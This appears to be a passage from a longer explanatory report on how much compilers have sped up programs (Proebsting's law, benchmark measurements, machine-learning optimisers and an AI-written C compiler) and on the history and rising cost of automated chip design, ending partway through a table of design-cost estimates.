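The test program in the Copenhagen measurements computed 5 to the power 5 in a deliberately laborious way, by listing all 3,125 possible sequences of five items drawn from a set of five. Specialising the interpreter made this 8.1 times as fast, but the compiled program still went through every sequence. The power5 function gets the same answer with three multiplications. Mix could not produce this shorter method because it only simplifies the steps of the method it is given.

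The difference grows with the size of the problem. Computing 5 to the power 10 by listing sequences means going through almost 10 million of them, about 3,000 times as many as for 5 to the power 5, whether the program is interpreted or compiled. A better algorithm would need only four multiplications. Jones and colleagues expected partial evaluation to speed programs up by a roughly constant factor. They thought it unlikely to do better in general because it relies on a single technique, which generalises ordinary compiler optimisations.

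That factor can be large if the interpreter slows the program a great deal, but it is limited by the size of that slowdown. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of a natural self-interpreter, which is an interpreter for a language written in that same language. The program then runs as fast as it would without an interpreter. If a program runs through two interpreters, one on top of the other, and each makes it ten times slower, removing both makes it 100 times as fast and leaves no interpreter overhead to remove.

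## How much faster have compilers made programs?

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed a counterpart to Moore's law: advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year. People then commonly assumed that hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, or about 59 per cent a year. (Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors, not speed.) Over 18 years, hardware improving at that rate would become about 4,000 times as fast, while better compilers would make programs twice as fast.

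### Proebsting's reasoning

Proebsting, as quoted in Confabulator's *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), proposed measuring the total speedup from optimisation by compiling a set of programs with a good compiler, once with optimisation on and once with it off, and comparing the running times. He assumed that optimisation made typical programs about four times faster and that research on it had gone on for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, so on these assumptions optimisation research doubled program speed about every 18 years.

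Scott (2001) pointed out in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting chose both numbers to get a period that resembled Moore's 18 months. Proebsting's real aim was to persuade researchers to work less on optimisation and more on programmers' productivity. In a later talk, quoted in *The Least Important Open Problem in Programming Languages* (Wiseman, 2005), he used that phrase to describe optimisation and argued that algorithms and design make the big difference.

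The calculation gives only an average. It cannot show whether the gains came steadily or mostly in the first few years.

### Measurements

Scott, at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment with SPEC95, a standard collection of test programs, on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha 21164 processor. He measured the unoptimised speeds himself and used the manufacturer's best published figures for the optimised speeds.

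Optimisation made eight programs that mainly process whole numbers and text run 3.3 times as fast on average, with a range from 2.4 to 5.0. Nine scientific programs that mainly calculate with decimal fractions (floating-point numbers) ran 8.1 times as fast on average, with a range from 3.5 to 17.3. Scott took 1955 as the start of optimisation research and converted these averages into speed gains of 2.8 and 4.9 per cent a year.

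The integer ratio understates what compiler research had achieved, because the manufacturer's C compiler improved short sequences of instructions and chose efficient ones even with optimisation off. The ratio for the scientific programs may be an overstatement, since Scott took the unoptimised speeds from a different compiler, GNU Fortran, and part of the ratio may reflect the difference between the two products.

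A more direct test compares an old compiler with a new one on the same machine. In *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine used the April 2010 and August 2020 versions of the Clang compiler to compile meshoptimizer, his library for processing 3D models, and timed its algorithms. Most ran 10 to 20 per cent faster with the newer compiler, and a few ran slightly slower. Proebsting's law predicts a speed-up of about 50 per cent over that period. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law's doubling time from 18 years to 50.

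He did not claim that the test was rigorous, and he had already tuned the library carefully by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve. Anton Ertl, who works on compilers, supported this explanation in a comment on the first version of the post, *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?* (2021). He had tested GCC versions from 1997 and 2015 on several variants of one small program, and the newer version sped up the untuned variants considerably but the hand-tuned ones very little. But Ertl added that programmers usually tune code when its speed matters.

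GCC's history is similar. Shape of Code's *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor* includes an analysis of Vladimir Makarov's measurements of nine GCC releases from 2003 to 2010, all made on one computer. Integer programs got about 0.6 per cent faster per release when compiled as 32-bit code and 1.4 per cent faster as 64-bit code, with releases roughly a year apart. Floating-point programs in C got about 12 per cent faster per release as 32-bit code, though that estimate is imprecise, and 1.4 per cent faster as 64-bit code. GCC's developers may have tuned it for these well-known test programs before 2003, which would leave little to gain afterwards.

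The language Racket is a contrary case. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (samth, 2021) reports timings for one program, which draws a fractal called the Mandelbrot set, on versions from 2004 and 2021. The running time fell from 18.57 seconds to 1.184 seconds, a speed-up of 15.7 times. The 2004 version interpreted bytecode, whereas the 2021 version compiles to machine code. Much of the speed-up is therefore probably a one-time gain from no longer interpreting, like the factor of 40 that Hart and Levin reported for Lisp.

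| Comparison | Years | Speed-up | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proebsting's assumption | 36 | 4 | 4% | 18 years |
| Scott, integer programs | 45 | 3.3 | 3% | 26 years |
| Scott, floating-point programs | 45 | 8.1 | 5% | 15 years |
| GCC releases, 32-bit integer programs | 7 | about 1.05 | under 1% | about 100 years |
| Clang, Kapoulkine's library | 10 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1–2% | 39 to 75 years |
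| Racket, one program | 17 | 15.7 | 18% | 4 years |

Proebsting's 4 per cent therefore looks too high for established compilers of C-like languages in recent decades. The two rows that start in 1955 include the early period, when compiler writers had not yet added the most valuable optimisations.

### Do compilers get faster too?

The test collections include GCC itself, so they also measure how much compilers benefit from their own optimisations. In Scott's test, optimisation made GCC 2.8 times as fast. In Makarov's data, an old copy of GCC ran about 11 per cent faster when compiled by the 2010 release than by the 2003 release.

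But newer compilers also do more work. Kapoulkine found that the 2020 version of Clang took 2.2 times as long as the 2010 version to compile his library with full optimisation. The extra analysis added more time than ten years of better optimisation saved, so a programmer who kept the same computer would have waited longer for each build. The compiler's output improved slightly with each round of this loop, while the compiler itself became slower.

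### What these tests miss

Comparisons that start in 2003 or 2010 leave out the gains earlier compilers had already made. IBM designed its first Fortran compiler, released in 1957, to compete with machine code written by hand, so compilers have optimised programs almost from the beginning. The on-off test captures more of these gains, but its "unoptimised" baseline still includes whatever a compiler does by default.

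The tests also give compilers little credit for supporting new hardware. Many processors now have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. These speed up a program only if a compiler or a programmer uses them, yet people usually attribute the gain to the chip. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) records a reply that some compiler optimisations eventually move into the hardware, which then gets the credit for them too.

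Old test programs also omit ways of programming that were slow when the programs were written. John Regehr, a compiler researcher, observes that good optimisation research often makes such impractical methods usable, such as whole numbers of unlimited size. In *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, he adds that most future software will be in high-level languages, which depend on the optimiser to remove the layers that make them convenient. The Racket test gives an idea of the size of this effect. A version of the same program that used newer language features ran in 0.255 seconds, 73 times as fast as in 2004, and one that also used several processor cores ran in 0.125 seconds.

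Programmers' time matters most for the feedback loop, because people write the next compiler. Confabulator quotes an estimate called Yannis' law, which says that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. The estimate is based on a well-known exercise, writing an indexing program, which took a good programmer a week or two in 1972 and was expected to take an hour or two in 2003. That is about 40 times faster after 31 years, or a gain of 12.5 per cent a year. One exercise is weak evidence, and the estimate's author credits reusable software, education and faster machines as well as better languages and tools. But if the estimate is roughly right, programmers' productivity has grown about three times as fast as Proebsting's rate for program speed.

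Small gains, even 1 per cent a year, can also be worth paying for because they apply to so many machines at no cost to the people who run them. Regehr estimates that only a few thousand people work on compiler optimisation, while nearly everyone who uses a computer benefits.

### The compiler's share in one example

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that future gains in speed must come largely from software, algorithms and the organisation of chips, because transistors are close to their minimum size. Their best-known example is a short Python program that multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast, and further work made it 62,806 times as fast as the original, according to Mytton in *Paper notes*.

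An MIT course teaches a version of this example with slightly different timings. Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, lists each step, so readers can separate the compiler's contribution from the programmer's. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and the machine has 18 cores, each of which can run part of a program independently.

| Change | Mainly due to | Seconds afterwards | Speed-up |
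|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original Python program | – | 21,042 | – |
| Rewrite in C | both | 1,156 | 18.2 |
| Reorder the loops | programmer | 178 | 6.5 |
| Switch on optimisation | compiler | 54.6 | 3.25 |
| Divide the work among 18 cores | programmer | 3.04 | 18.0 |
| Split the matrices into blocks | programmer | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Allow the compiler to use newer vector instructions | compiler | 0.70 | 1.87 |
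| Choose vector instructions by hand, with other tuning | programmer | 0.39 | 1.76 |

The total speed-up is a factor of about 53,000. The two compiler steps together account for a factor of 6, and the four programmer steps for about 480. The remaining factor of 18 came from both the programmer, who rewrote the program in C, and the compiler, which makes C fast by translating it in advance. Even if that whole step is attributed to the compiler, compilers account for a factor of about 110, well below the programmer's 480.

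The division is not exact, because the programmer changed only one word of the loop to use all 18 cores, and other software distributed the work. Matrix multiplication is also an unusually favourable case, according to the course itself, because it splits easily into independent parts and the original program used about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the machine's capacity. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the regular gains that smaller transistors had brought.

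### Why the returns are small

A compiler may change a program only if the result stays correct for every possible input. This rules out many changes that a programmer could make safely. In ordinary algebra, for example, the order of additions does not matter. In floating-point arithmetic it does, because a computer typically keeps only about 16 digits:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

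In the second line, the 1 is too small to affect the huge number and disappears. A compiler therefore cannot regroup additions to suit the vector instructions unless the programmer permits it. The vector step in the MIT example needed this permission, which programmers give by turning on a setting called "fast math".

Similarly, when a loop reads one list of numbers and writes another, changing the order of its steps may change the results if the two lists overlap in memory. The programmer may know that the lists never overlap, but the compiler has to prove it before changing the order.

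Finding the best permitted version is also hard. No compiler can always produce the shortest possible program. If it could, it would reduce every program that runs forever without output to a single instruction that jumps to itself. Compiling a program that produces no output would then show whether it ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

Practical compilers miss much simpler equivalences. Shape of Code tested GCC and LLVM, the system underlying Clang, on 27 ways of writing the same small calculation. Each compiler produced four different instruction sequences, although one would have worked for all 27.

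Compilers face some problems that a computer could solve in principle but that would take too long. One is deciding which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Another is choosing which optimisations to apply, because one can spoil the effect of another. GCC 4.5.0 had 174 optimisation settings, which give more than 10⁵² combinations if each is simply on or off. Compilers therefore rely on heuristics, rules that usually work well. According to Shape of Code, searching for better combinations for a particular program has brought improvements of up to 13 per cent over GCC's standard settings, so even a good search found only modest gains that the heuristics had missed.

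Memory speed also limits how much a compiler can help, because better instructions save little time when the processor is waiting for data. A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. In an analysis of 4,332 computers, Shape of Code found that the memory's peak transfer rate explained about five times as much of the variation in integer performance as the processor's clock rate did.

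The reordered loops in the MIT example show how large this effect can be. The machine fetches memory in blocks that hold eight of the matrix's numbers. A loop that reads along a row uses all eight, while a loop that reads down a column uses one and may have to fetch the block again later. The program does the same multiplications in any order, but the fastest order took 178 seconds and the slowest took 3,057. Compilers can reorder simple loops, but they can seldom safely change how a program arranges its data, because that arrangement usually reflects decisions its author made throughout the source code.

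### Has machine learning changed the rate?

Machine learning can replace some of a compiler's hand-written rules. In *MLGO* (2021), Google researchers trained a model to decide when LLVM should copy a function's body into the place that calls it. The model made programs up to 7 per cent smaller than the existing rule did. A similar model for assigning registers let some of Google's data-centre programs handle 0.3 to 1.5 per cent more requests per second. Ordinary compiler work produces gains of about this size in a year or so.

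Other systems search for faster versions of small, heavily used pieces of code. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in *Nature* in 2023, built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for correct, fast results. Its routines, now in LLVM's standard C++ library, sped up sorting by up to 70 per cent for very short lists but only about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000 items.

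AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. It made one matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. It also improved code that a compiler had already optimised, speeding up a routine called FlashAttention by up to 32.5 per cent. Each of these gains applies to a single routine, so they are more like the programmer's steps in the MIT example than the compiler's. They do not show that programs in general are gaining speed at a higher annual rate.

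Language models can now write compilers. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write a C compiler from scratch. The copies produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and Carlini wrote tests and checking tools but did not supervise each step.

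The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the video tool FFmpeg. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's toughest. But it needed GCC to compile the small part of Linux that starts it up on ordinary PC processors, and its assembler remained unreliable. It cannot compile itself, because it compiles C and is written in Rust.

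The project also relied on GCC as a standard of correctness. When the 16 copies all got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, so different copies could work on different faults.

Even with all its optimisations on, the Claude compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Optimisation made programs roughly three times as fast in both Scott's integer tests and the MIT example. If GCC's optimisations do the same for current programs, the Claude compiler's output would take at least three times as long to run as GCC's best.

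These limits may not last. Carlini had set earlier models the same task, and Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, though it could not compile any large real project. The next version, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile Linux. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks this kind of AI programming automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. So far, its clearest effect on compilers is to reduce the human labour of writing them, which none of the tests of Proebsting's law measures.

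## How did computers come to design chips?

Engineers began using computers to design computers in the 1950s, before anyone sold chips. At first the computers only checked the engineers' work and listed the wires. By the early 1990s, programs were also choosing logic gates, arranging them and drawing the connections, while people still decided what to build.

### Checking equations and listing wires

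*A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* (Cray and Kisch, c. 1954) describes how Remington Rand Univac used its 1103 computer to help design other machines. These machines consisted of magnetic switches, and for each switch a designer wrote an equation specifying which signals it received. A typical machine needed several hundred to several thousand equations. Writing them took weeks or months, and nobody had seriously tried to automate that part.

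The 1103 did three other jobs. It checked the equations against the limits of the hardware, such as the number of signals a switch could receive, in several hours instead of several weeks. Then it simulated the new machine. The designer typed a pattern of 1s representing pressed buttons on the control panel, and the 1103 solved all the equations for each tick of the clock and printed which lights would be on. Finally, it assigned the switches to racks and printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions in a few hours. Designers now had time to work out several designs in full and compare them.

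IBM was using its 704 and 705 computers in a similar way to develop its 7000 series, according to *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958). Engineers sketched logic diagrams, and clerks who knew nothing about circuits encoded the sketches for punched cards. The computer checked the logic, worked out the wiring and printed a clean diagram. It left every block where the engineer had put it, because engineers would have struggled to follow a rearranged diagram. Kloomok and colleagues stressed that the computer "does not replace the design judgment and knowledge of the engineer".

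### Finding paths and dividing circuits

Drawing the wires automatically required a method for finding a path between two points without crossing anything already there. Lee (1961), in *An Algorithm for Path Connections and Its Applications*, supplied one that engineers now call maze routing. The program divides the surface into squares and marks those that are already occupied. It writes 1 in every free square next to the start, 2 in every free square next to a 1, and so on until it reaches the target. In this small example, S is the start, T is the target and X marks an occupied square:

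```
2  1  2  3  4
1  S  1  X  5
2  1  2  X  T
```

The target, T, is six steps from the start, S. The program draws the wire by going back from T to the 5, the 4, the 3 and so on until it reaches S. The method always finds a shortest path if any path exists, but it handles one wire at a time, and each finished wire is an obstacle for the next.

*Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981) reports that programs completed 80 to 100 per cent of the connections on IBM's circuit boards in the 1960s. People fitted in the rest by hand or attached loose wires. Nobody can attach a loose wire to a chip, so chips needed better routing. IBM's later programs first planned roughly which regions each wire would cross, moved wires out of overcrowded regions, and then chose exact positions. For more than 90 per cent of chips, they completed 96 per cent of the connections. Placement and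 routing together took one to two hours on a large computer, and engineers finished the remaining wires on a screen.

A large circuit also has to be divided among several boards or regions, preferably with few connections between them. Forty parts can form two equal groups in about 69 billion ways, so trying every division is impractical even for a small circuit. Kernighan and Lin (1970) gave a faster method in *An Efficient Heuristic Procedure for Partitioning Graphs*. It starts with any division and repeatedly swaps the pair of parts that gives the best result, even if that swap makes the division worse. After a series of swaps, it returns to the best division it found. The answer is usually good but may not be the best possible. The same is true of most chip design software, because exact solutions would take far too long.

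### Simulating circuits

Engineers also needed to know whether a circuit would work before they paid to make it. SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* dates the memorandum introducing it to April 1973. SPICE combines equations for each component's behaviour with the rule that the current flowing into every junction equals the current flowing out. It solves the equations for one instant, moves forward a tiny step in time and solves them again.

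This kind of simulation is accurate but slow. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history by engineers who worked on Intel's processors and design tools, puts the practical limit in the 1970s at a few hundred transistors. Even the 4004, with 2,300 transistors, was too large to simulate whole.

Intel's engineers left out voltages so that they could simulate a complete processor. They wrote a program that represented each signal as 0 or 1 and calculated its value once per clock phase. Other engineers separately checked that the real signals would settle before the phase ended. For the 80286 processor of 1982, engineers wrote the program first, then translated it by hand into gates and transistors.

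### When drawing by hand stopped working

A chip's layout is a set of patterns, one for each layer of material. Early designers drew these patterns on paper and cut them into sheets of red film called rubylith. They fitted the transistors together like puzzle pieces, which made chips compact but left little room for changes. Federico Faggin, who designed the Z80 processor of 1976, once had to erase three weeks of work because the last few transistors would not fit, according to *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024).

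Gelsinger and colleagues give the transistor counts in this table and describe how the work changed.

| Intel processor | Year | Transistors | How Intel designed it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | Engineers worked mostly with pencil and paper |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | An attempt to simulate the gates failed |
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Engineers wrote a simulation first and translated it by hand |
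| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Programs arranged and wired most of the control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Programs turned a description of the control logic directly into a layout |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | Programs also proved that hand-drawn circuits matched their descriptions |

A person who could draw and check 20 transistors a day, 250 days a year, would need about half a year for the 4004, 55 years for the 386, 620 years for the Pentium and 67 million years for Nvidia's Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors. These figures overstate the work because much of a chip is repeated patterns, which people need to draw only once. For the same reason, manual layout did not end at an exact transistor count. Irregular control logic became impractical to draw by hand somewhere between the 80286 and the 486, but Intel's engineers still drew the Pentium's more regular arithmetic circuits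 by hand.

About 100 people eventually worked on the 486. Without better tools, Intel would have had to find, train and manage a much larger team, which was not an attractive option.

### Simpler rules

Programs could not match the irregular layouts of skilled designers, so engineers changed the way they designed chips. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1979) taught a simplified method that people could learn without manufacturing expertise. The method expressed the minimum widths and spacings on a chip as multiples of one length, called lambda, so a rule might require a wire to be at least three lambda wide. If a factory learned to print finer lines, lambda shrank, and in principle the same drawing still worked.

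From 1981, MOSIS, a service funded by the US military's research agency, let universities have their chip designs made. It put designs from many groups on the same silicon wafer so the groups could share the cost. Students and researchers could test their chips and the software that had helped design them.

Industry adopted another restriction, the standard cell, which is a ready-made layout for a gate or a small storage circuit. All cells have the same height, so a program can place them in rows and run wires between the rows. Cells waste some space, and Intel's project teams resisted a common library because each wanted its own special versions. But choosing among a few dozen known shapes is much easier for a program than drawing every transistor.

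### A placement worked by hand

A placement program determines where each cell goes. Long wires take up space and slow signals, so the program is designed to keep the total wire length short.

Take four blocks, A, B, C and D, in a row of four positions one unit apart. The circuit connects A to B, A to D, B to C and B to D.

| Connection | Length in order A B C D | Length in order A D B C |
|---|---:|---:|
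| A to B | 1 | 2 |
| A to D | 3 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 |
| B to D | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

The second order needs 29 per cent less wire for the same circuit, and no other order needs less. A, B and D are all connected to one another, which takes at least four units of wire when they are placed in a row, and the connection to C takes at least one more.

A person can check all 24 ways to arrange four blocks in a row. The automatically designed part of the 386 had 2,254 gates, and the number of ways to arrange that many in a row has more than 6,500 digits.

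A program could start with A B C D and make only swaps that shorten the wires. Swapping C and D reduces the total length from 7 to 6, and then swapping B and D reduces it to 5. In a large circuit, however, this method soon reaches an arrangement that no single swap improves, even though a very different one would be much better.

Simulated annealing avoids many of these dead ends by sometimes accepting a worse arrangement. If a change adds a length d to the wires, the program accepts it with probability

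e^(−d/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the program accepts a change that adds one unit about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.2, it accepts the same change less than 1 per cent of the time. The temperature starts high, so the blocks move freely, and gradually falls until the program makes almost nothing but improvements.

Intel used this method for the 386 by running TimberWolf, a program that a Berkeley graduate student had written. The project was behind schedule, and too large a layout would have made the chip impossible to manufacture. One team member later said that if managers had known the program's origin, "they would never have let us use it". With TimberWolf and Intel's own routing software, the team placed and wired the 2,254 gates in seven weeks, and the 386 finished ahead of schedule.

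### From descriptions to gates

People still had to choose most of the gates. Logic synthesis automates this step by converting a description of what a circuit should do into a network of gates. It can often simplify the logic on the way. For example,

(a and b) or (a and c) = a and (b or c)

The left side needs three gates and the right side needs two, but they always give the same result.

For the 486, Intel built a system around a synthesis program that students at Berkeley were still developing. Engineers described the control logic in a language Intel had designed for the purpose. The software separated the storage circuits from the rest of the logic, simplified that logic, chose cells from the library, then placed and wired them. Gelsinger and colleagues say the system was the first of its kind in a major microprocessor project, although several other companies had similar projects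 in the 1980s. They credit a combination of three things, none of which would have been enough alone: a formal language, synthesis, and CMOS, a type of circuit that made standard cells practical.

### A modern design flow

Today's engineers follow much the same sequence, with far more capable tools.

Chip designers start with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and silicon it may use. Simulations help them compare options, but people make the choice.

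Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A line might specify that the circuit must store the sum of "price" and "tax" in "total" at every clock tick. It resembles the line of ordinary source code that a compiler turns into four machine operations, but this one becomes a physical circuit that does the addition.

A synthesis program chooses the gates and tries to minimise area and power while meeting the required speed. To add two 32-bit numbers, it can use a small circuit that passes each carry from one digit to the next, as people do on paper. If that is too slow, it can use a larger circuit that works out many carries at once.

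During placement, engineers usually fix the positions of the largest blocks, and a program arranges millions of cells around them. The program minimises estimated wire length and avoids putting too many wires in one area, giving extra weight to connections that must be fast. Some companies now use machine learning for part of this work. Another program then lays out the branching wires that carry the clock signal, so that the signal reaches all parts of the chip at nearly the same time.

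The routing program draws the remaining wires on several layers of metal. It minimises their length and the number of times they change layers, and it must keep them far enough apart for the factory to print them.

Timing analysis checks whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. At 2 billion ticks a second, a signal has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If its gates take 380 picoseconds and its wires take 150, it arrives 30 picoseconds late. The software can then move the gates closer together or replace one with a stronger version, which changes the placement and routing again.

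This check is difficult because there are so many paths. If a signal passes through 30 stages and can take either of two routes through each, there are more than a billion possible paths. An IBM program from the late 1960s examined every path, but engineers hardly used it because it was slow and printed too much. Its successors work through the circuit gate by gate and record only the latest time a signal can arrive at each one. For the 30-stage circuit, they need to compare two arrival times at each of 30 points.

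Engineers verify the design throughout these steps. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years, so engineers simulate selected cases and use mathematical proofs where they can. Proofs work well for showing that the gates match the description, and Intel used them this way for hand-drawn circuits in the Pentium. But such proofs do not show that the description is what the engineers intended. Gelsinger and colleagues reported that simulations of the description still used more than 80 per cent of the design teams' computing resources. Other programs check that the finished layout contains the right connections and obeys the factory's rules.

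Finally, the engineers send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out because the files were once sent on magnetic tape. More software adjusts the shapes so they print correctly, and the factory makes the masks, the stencils for printing each layer.

### What people kept

People no longer draw most of a chip's transistors, but they still choose its purpose and overall organisation, produce the written description of the design, set the targets and decide when the chip has been tested enough. Gelsinger and colleagues noted that no program had replaced the written description as the starting point for processor design, although engineers used higher-level models to plan the chip.

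People also had to learn to use the tools well. Intel gave the Pentium's layout staff an editor that let them work with symbols for wires and transistors, but out of habit they kept drawing individual shapes. After basic training and some more automation, their productivity tripled within weeks.

### Each generation helps design the next

Case and colleagues recorded which computers ran IBM's design software in three periods.

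| IBM computer from the period | Logic circuits | Computers that ran the design software |
|---|---:|---|
| 7094 II | 9,000 | 704 and 705 |
| 3033 | 90,000 | 7094 and System/360 |
| 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

Intel's 386 team ran TimberWolf on an IBM 3081. Late in the 486 project, Intel began moving its design work to desktop workstations, and the engineers were keen to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. Intel also linked its workstations around the world so simulations could run on computers whose users had gone home for the night.

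This is a feedback loop, and Gelsinger and colleagues credit the growth in computing power with a very significant gain in design productivity since the 1990s. But it did not make new processors arrive sooner. Intel's managers wanted a new one every two years, yet the 386 came three years after the 80286, and the 486 and the Pentium each came four years after its predecessor. Intel used the better tools and faster computers to make each design larger, and the Pentium had 23 times as many transistors as the 80286.

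## Why did chip design grow costlier as its tools improved?

Better tools cut the work that each transistor required, but the number of transistors on a chip grew faster than the work per transistor fell, so design teams kept growing. Engineers call the mismatch between these two rates the design productivity gap.

### Where the 58 and 21 per cent come from

The usual figures are that the number of transistors on a chip grows by 58 per cent a year, while the number one engineer can design grows by 21 per cent. Both come from SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) rounded them to 60 and 20 per cent, and took its chart from a strategic review of March 1996. Spencer, who spoke for SEMATECH, described the forecast as the consensus of a group of design experts in industry, government and universities.

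In the Purdue University lecture *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, Raghunathan (2023) reproduces SEMATECH's chart and a table of staff and costs. SEMATECH assumed that each design took three years and that each staff member cost $150,000 a year. The last column is the staff cost divided by the number of transistors.

| Year | Transistors | Staff | Staff cost | Cost per transistor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
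| 1997 | 13 million | 210 | $90 million | $6.90 |
| 1998 | 20 million | 270 | $120 million | $6.00 |
| 1999 | 32 million | 360 | $160 million | $5.00 |
| 2002 | 130 million | 800 | $360 million | $2.80 |

Over these five years the number of transistors on a chip rises tenfold, while each person's output rises only about 2.6-fold, so the staff must grow almost fourfold. The chip therefore costs almost four times as much to design, even though the design cost per transistor falls by about 60 per cent.

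After ten years the two rates are far apart:

1.58¹⁰ ≈ 97

1.21¹⁰ ≈ 6.7

97 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 14

A company that wanted to use every available transistor would need 14 times as many engineers, or about 3,000 people instead of 210.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate used for transistors. Growth of 58 per cent a year doubles the number every 18 months, whereas Moore's forecast of a doubling every two years implies 41 per cent. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives SEMATECH's rates as about 40 per cent for transistors and 20 per cent for design productivity, and at those rates the factor after ten years is less than 5. Foster also says the industry never felt the effects of the gap. SEMATECH had charted "potential" complexity, the number of transistors that factories would be able to print, and no company had to design all of them from scratch.

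The productivity rate was also uncertain. In *Design and test* (1998), Richard Howard of Lucent Technologies complained that the industry had good measures for every other part of its planning but only rudimentary ones for design productivity.

Even so, the forecast worried people who planned the industry's research. Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, concluded in 2001 that the cost of designing a transistor would grow exponentially relative to the cost of making one, and that only valuable chips that sold in large numbers would remain affordable. Kahng's *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* also cites a Japanese estimate that memory would fill 94 per cent of a chip's area by 2014 if companies did not increase their design effort. Memory is easy to design because it repeats one small circuit, but a chip that is nearly all memory can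 do little computing.

### The industry's cost model

The best-known estimates of design costs come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which scientists and engineers from many companies and universities set out what the industry would need over the next 15 years. Its working group on design introduced a cost model in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001). The core of the model is one formula:

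design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per engineer-year) × yearly cost of an engineer and tools

The productivity figures come from Gartner/Dataquest, a market research firm, which put an engineer's output in 1990 at 4,000 gates a year, or 16,000 transistors. In the model, an engineer's salary and overheads start at $181,568 in 1990 and rise 5 per cent a year, while the cost of that engineer's design software starts at $99,301 and rises 3.9 per cent a year. By 2001 the two total about $460,000.

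The reference chip for 2001 is a 3-million-gate processor for a handheld organiser. At 1990 productivity, designing it would have taken 750 engineer-years and cost about $345 million. At 2001 productivity, estimated at 91,000 gates per engineer-year, it took 33 engineer-years and cost about $15 million. These figures are rounded; the published costs are $342 million and $15 million.

The working group credited the improvement to five innovations.

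| Innovation | Year | Gates per engineer-year | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1990 | 4,000 | – |
| Programs that place and wire blocks | 1993 | 5,550 | 1.4 times |
| One engineer takes a block from description to layout | 1995 | 9,090 | 1.6 times |
| Reuse of blocks of up to 74,999 gates | 1997 | 40,000 | 4.4 times |
| Reuse of blocks of up to 1 million gates | 1999 | 56,000 | 1.4 times |
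| Integrated software from synthesis to layout | 2001 | 91,000 | 1.6 times |

Only the first and last innovations are new software in the strict sense, and together they account for a factor of about 2.3. Giving each engineer a wider job accounts for a factor of 1.6, though better software may have made that possible. The two kinds of reuse account for 6.2, so on these estimates engineers gained most of their productivity by designing less of each chip themselves.

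The percentages behind the table look like rounded judgements, because the gains for 1993 and 1999 are both listed as 38.9 per cent and those for 1995 and 2001 as 63.6 per cent. A Japanese working group estimated 1999 productivity at 360,000 gates per engineer-year for new circuits and 720,000 for reused ones, 6 and 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure for that year.

### The chip that would have cost $7.7 billion

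The working group updated the comparison in later editions, including *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Design*, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* and *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design*. The reference chip changed, and the hypothetical case in each edition left out a different set of innovations.

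| Edition | Hardware design cost | Without the innovations | Ratio | Actual cost including software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
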